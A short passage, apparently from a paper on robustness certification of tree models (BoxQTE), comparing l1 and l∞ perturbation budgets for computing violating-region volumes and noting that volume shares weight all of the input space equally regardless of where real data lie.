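BoxQTE limits each feature separately, as l∞ does. The logic solver could handle an l1 budget, since the sum of absolute changes can be written with linear constraints. But the volumes would be harder to compute, because an l1 budget cuts off the corners of the enlarged boxes, so the violating regions are no longer boxes. In the example tree at a budget of 0.1, the violating share is 25% under l1 and 26% under l∞. The l∞ share is never smaller than the l1 share at the same budget, so existing l∞ results give an upper bound on the l1 share.

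These shares give every part of the input space equal weight, including parts where no real person would be. The share of the volume could be the same whether a model of income is unstable mainly for 17-year-olds with doctorates or mainly for the most common kind of applicant. Certificates on a test set reflect where the data lie, but they leave the space between the test inputs largely unexamined.
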